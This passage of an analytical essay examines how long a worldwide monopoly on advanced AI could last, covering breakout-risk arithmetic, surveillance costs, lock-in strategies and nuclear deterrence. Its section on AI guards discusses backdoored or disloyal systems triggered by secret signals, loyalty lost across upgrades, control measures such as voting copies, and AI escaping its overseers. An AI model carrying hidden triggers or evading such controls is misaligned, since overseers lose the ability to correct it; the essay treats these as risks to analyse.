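| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically never | 7 years |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 years |

The yearly risk, h, is the combined risk from all challengers. If twenty countries or groups each have a one in 2,000 chance of breaking out in a given year, h is already 1%. To lower h to 0.01%, the monopolist would have to cut each one's chance to one in 200,000. By comparison, the nuclear powers have failed to stop a newcomer about once every ten years since 1963.

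### Rising and falling risk

The yearly risk, h, can also change. Better algorithms raise it by letting smaller, less conspicuous groups train a model of a given capability, which is also why a legal limit on computing power has to keep falling. If h starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years, the monopoly will probably fail within 57 years, compared with 693 years if h stays at 0.1%.

Better surveillance lowers the risk, and so does a growing lead if the monopolist uses it to find and stop challengers. If h starts at 1% and halves every ten years, all the future risks add up to so little that the monopoly has an 86% chance of never failing. But h has to keep falling towards zero. If it levels off at 0.01% because of some danger the monopolist can't remove, the monopoly will eventually fail, though probably not for thousands of years. (These numbers are invented.)

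### The case that it could last

The most detailed argument for permanence is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that an institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could probably use AGI to keep its position for at least millions of years, though they don't claim that anyone is likely to try.

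Past governments fell for several reasons, and outside intervention is one of the two that matter most for a technology monopoly. The Aztec empire, for example, lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. A power that governed the whole world would face no such outsiders.

Technological change can also strengthen new groups and ideas, as the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues think this would stop once people had invented all the major technologies. They also doubt that any invention before then could let a powerless faction defeat a ruler with unlimited loyal AI workers. That seems too confident for weapons that need few people, such as an engineered virus. They do accept that a dominant power would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, and they are unsure whether hackers could do worldwide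 damage to a highly centralized system.

Surveillance might be affordable. An extreme version would assign one AI guard to every person. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and by one estimate these chips could do at least roughly as much computing as a human brain. A guard running around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year. Guards for everyone alive would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output, but guards for the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would have cost only about $6 billion. The price of computing has also fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Monitoring capable people whom nobody has identified would be harder.

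In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill also expects new inventions to stop disrupting those in power at "technological maturity", when society has discovered essentially everything it could. He thinks disruption would decline before then, because discoveries would come more slowly as fewer remained.

Technological maturity would not help a monopolist in every way, though. With nothing new left to invent, the monopolist could stay ahead only by denying the technology to others. A challenger who learned everything there was to know would have caught up permanently. And if the best possible methods needed so little equipment that a small workshop could build a dangerous AI system, h would stay high even though research had ended.

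### Turning a short monopoly into a long one

A monopolist doesn't need a plan for the next thousand years at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably keep power for 10 years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues add that a dominant power could spread the cost over time and improve its methods as it learned.

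If "very probably" means a 95% chance of surviving each period, the government has a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, which cover 10,230 years. It has a 42% chance of surviving seventeen, which cover more than a million years. It can last this long because each period is twice as long as the last but no riskier, so the yearly risk keeps halving. But it would have no chance of lasting forever unless its chance of surviving each period also rose from 95% towards certainty.

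The same process could start with a restriction meant to be temporary. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the country leading in AI could pause frontier development for a month, then extend the pause if it needed more time to think. He hopes this would lead to wiser decisions. But a government could also keep extending a ban on its rivals' research, and each extension could sound reasonable.

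A reader, Jacob Watts, objected that the story about rulers assumes their motives never change. A later ruler might prefer to sell the technology, or might no longer fear the people it would strengthen. MacAskill partly answers this in his earlier essay. A ruler could have an AI system enforce a set of rules, and keep copies of the original system to check its successors. The monopoly would then depend on the AI staying loyal rather than on what the ruler's heirs wanted.

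### Why it would have to cover the whole world

A monopolist may want to stop research altogether, because new technology can threaten a ruler's hold on power and new ideas might change the goals of its AI guards. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it would not need to make any progress to do so.

A monopolist that stops advancing can stay ahead indefinitely only if everyone else stops too. If it halts with a ten-year lead, a rival advancing at the monopolist's former pace will catch up in ten years, and one advancing a tenth as fast will catch up in a century. The economist Bryan Caplan describes a similar problem for dictatorships in *What the Future Holds*. As long as freer countries exist, a dictatorship has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind. He therefore regards movement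 towards world government as the great political danger.

Threats of sabotage alone probably can't stop progress everywhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the mutual sabotage Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect could slow AI but probably not halt it permanently, because developers would eventually no longer need the large data centres that a rival could attack.

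A worldwide monopoly might also decay from within. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?* that some systems decay and die instead of improving, and that global government may make the whole world more prone to this. For example, inspectors who haven't found anything for fifty years may lose their funding and their best staff. But if everyone lived under the same decaying system, potential challengers might weaken too.

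Hanson later qualified his view in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He now worries about a competent world government with bad values, which might avoid collapse by tying its policies to measurable long-term goals.

Even control of the whole Earth might not be enough to keep a technology monopoly indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues say a dominant power may have to stop people from leaving for space without permission, since they could build a rival civilization there.

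### Guards who could become rivals

Somebody has to operate the technology, and that person could turn it against the monopolist. Amadori and colleagues warn that a country could win an AI race and then suffer a "snap coup" by whoever controls its most powerful system. For instance, an engineer might build a hidden way to take control of the system.

A government can gain some protection from its suppliers by dividing control of a technology among several of them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a government with only one capable AI supplier would have no leverage over it, and that the American government has deliberately kept more than one. But each extra supplier is another organization that knows how to build the technology. A government that wants to keep a monopoly therefore has to choose between depending on one powerful supplier and having several that could compete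 with it.

AI guards might solve this problem if they stayed loyal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing them in thousands of simulated situations, resetting them often, and letting several copies vote on important decisions. If each of five copies independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that a majority goes wrong is about one in 100,000. But voting would not help against a flaw or hidden instruction that all five share.

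A disloyal system might also behave well until it received a signal that its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising any system that receives such an unusual input and examining its internal computations. They think enough investment would more likely than not make AI transparent enough for this. But they are less sure about keeping AI loyal than about storing its goals or surviving outside threats.

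Upgrades create another risk, because a monopolist's AI may not stay loyal from one version to the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI won't help it trample on other countries. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee. A monopolist could try to pass on loyalty in the same way, but AI behaviour is hard to steer even in one system, and presumably harder over many generations. If each upgrade had a 99% chance of preserving loyalty, the chance of it surviving 100 upgrades would be only 37%. The monopolist could avoid this risk by never upgrading, but then it could not safely leave any rival outside its control.

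Some researchers think permanent control is impossible. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares such control to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. This standard is too strict for errors that the monopolist can notice and correct. It is more reasonable for AI far more capable than its overseers, since one serious error might leave nobody able to correct it. The human monopolist would then lose control, although the AI might keep a monopoly of its own.

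### When a lead is not decisive

A monopolist can enforce a worldwide ban only if strong countries can't resist it. Many people who want to win an AI race expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to take over the world. Amadori and colleagues describe how the leader could then stop every other AI programme by threat or force. Some hope to avoid violence. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that once the United States has clearly won, it could promise not to interfere with China and other countries, and to share the benefits with them, if they accept limits on developing the technology.

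Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead will be that decisive. An AI system at level 30 on some scale might defeat a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which even a very intelligent system can't produce without factories. The rival could also steal the leading model or sabotage its developer. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, while stopping the most determined state thieves would take level 5.

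MacAskill expects self-improving AI to progress so fast that even a small lead becomes decisive. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI.

Nuclear weapons make it even harder to force a strong country to comply. If a country can launch 300 warheads and the leader's defences stop 99% of them, three get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is 5%. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defences would have to intercept each warhead with a probability of about 99.965%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some analysts fear AI could make defences this reliable, or find the submarines and mobile launchers before they fire. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligent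 AI would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a nuclear power could protect its own AI programme indefinitely, and the monopoly would never cover the whole world. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make countries quicker to attack in a crisis.

### Which premises evidence can test

Most of these disagreements are partly empirical, but researchers can test some premises much sooner than others.

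| Premise | What could test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups will never be able to build the technology | Yearly measurements of the computing power a given capability needs | The amount is still falling, and nobody knows the limit |
| The monopolist can find every serious challenger | Exercises in which inspectors search for hidden sites | Large data centres are conspicuous, but small ones may not be |
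| AI guards stay loyal through upgrades | Long series of models that testers try to corrupt | Developers can't yet guarantee this for one model |
| A lead in AI gives decisive power | Weapons tests and war games, though only a war could settle it | Experts disagree |
| Invention eventually ends | Nothing in advance | None |
| The monopolist will always want the monopoly | Records of how rulers and their successors treated restrictions | Rulers have changed their minds, but none had AI to enforce the rules |

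A long record without a breakout would not show that the risk was tiny. By the usual 95% standard, fifty years without one are compatible with a yearly risk of almost 6%. Showing that the yearly risk was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 years without a breakout. Anyone who claims a monopoly could last that long therefore has to argue from how its controls work, and might overlook a way around them.

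But uncertainty about h also makes a very long monopoly more likely than the average value of h implies. If there is a 10% chance that h is practically zero and a 90% chance that it is 1%, the monopoly has about a 10% chance of lasting a thousand years, because it almost certainly lasts if h is practically zero. Using the average h of 0.9% would instead give a chance of about one in 8,400.
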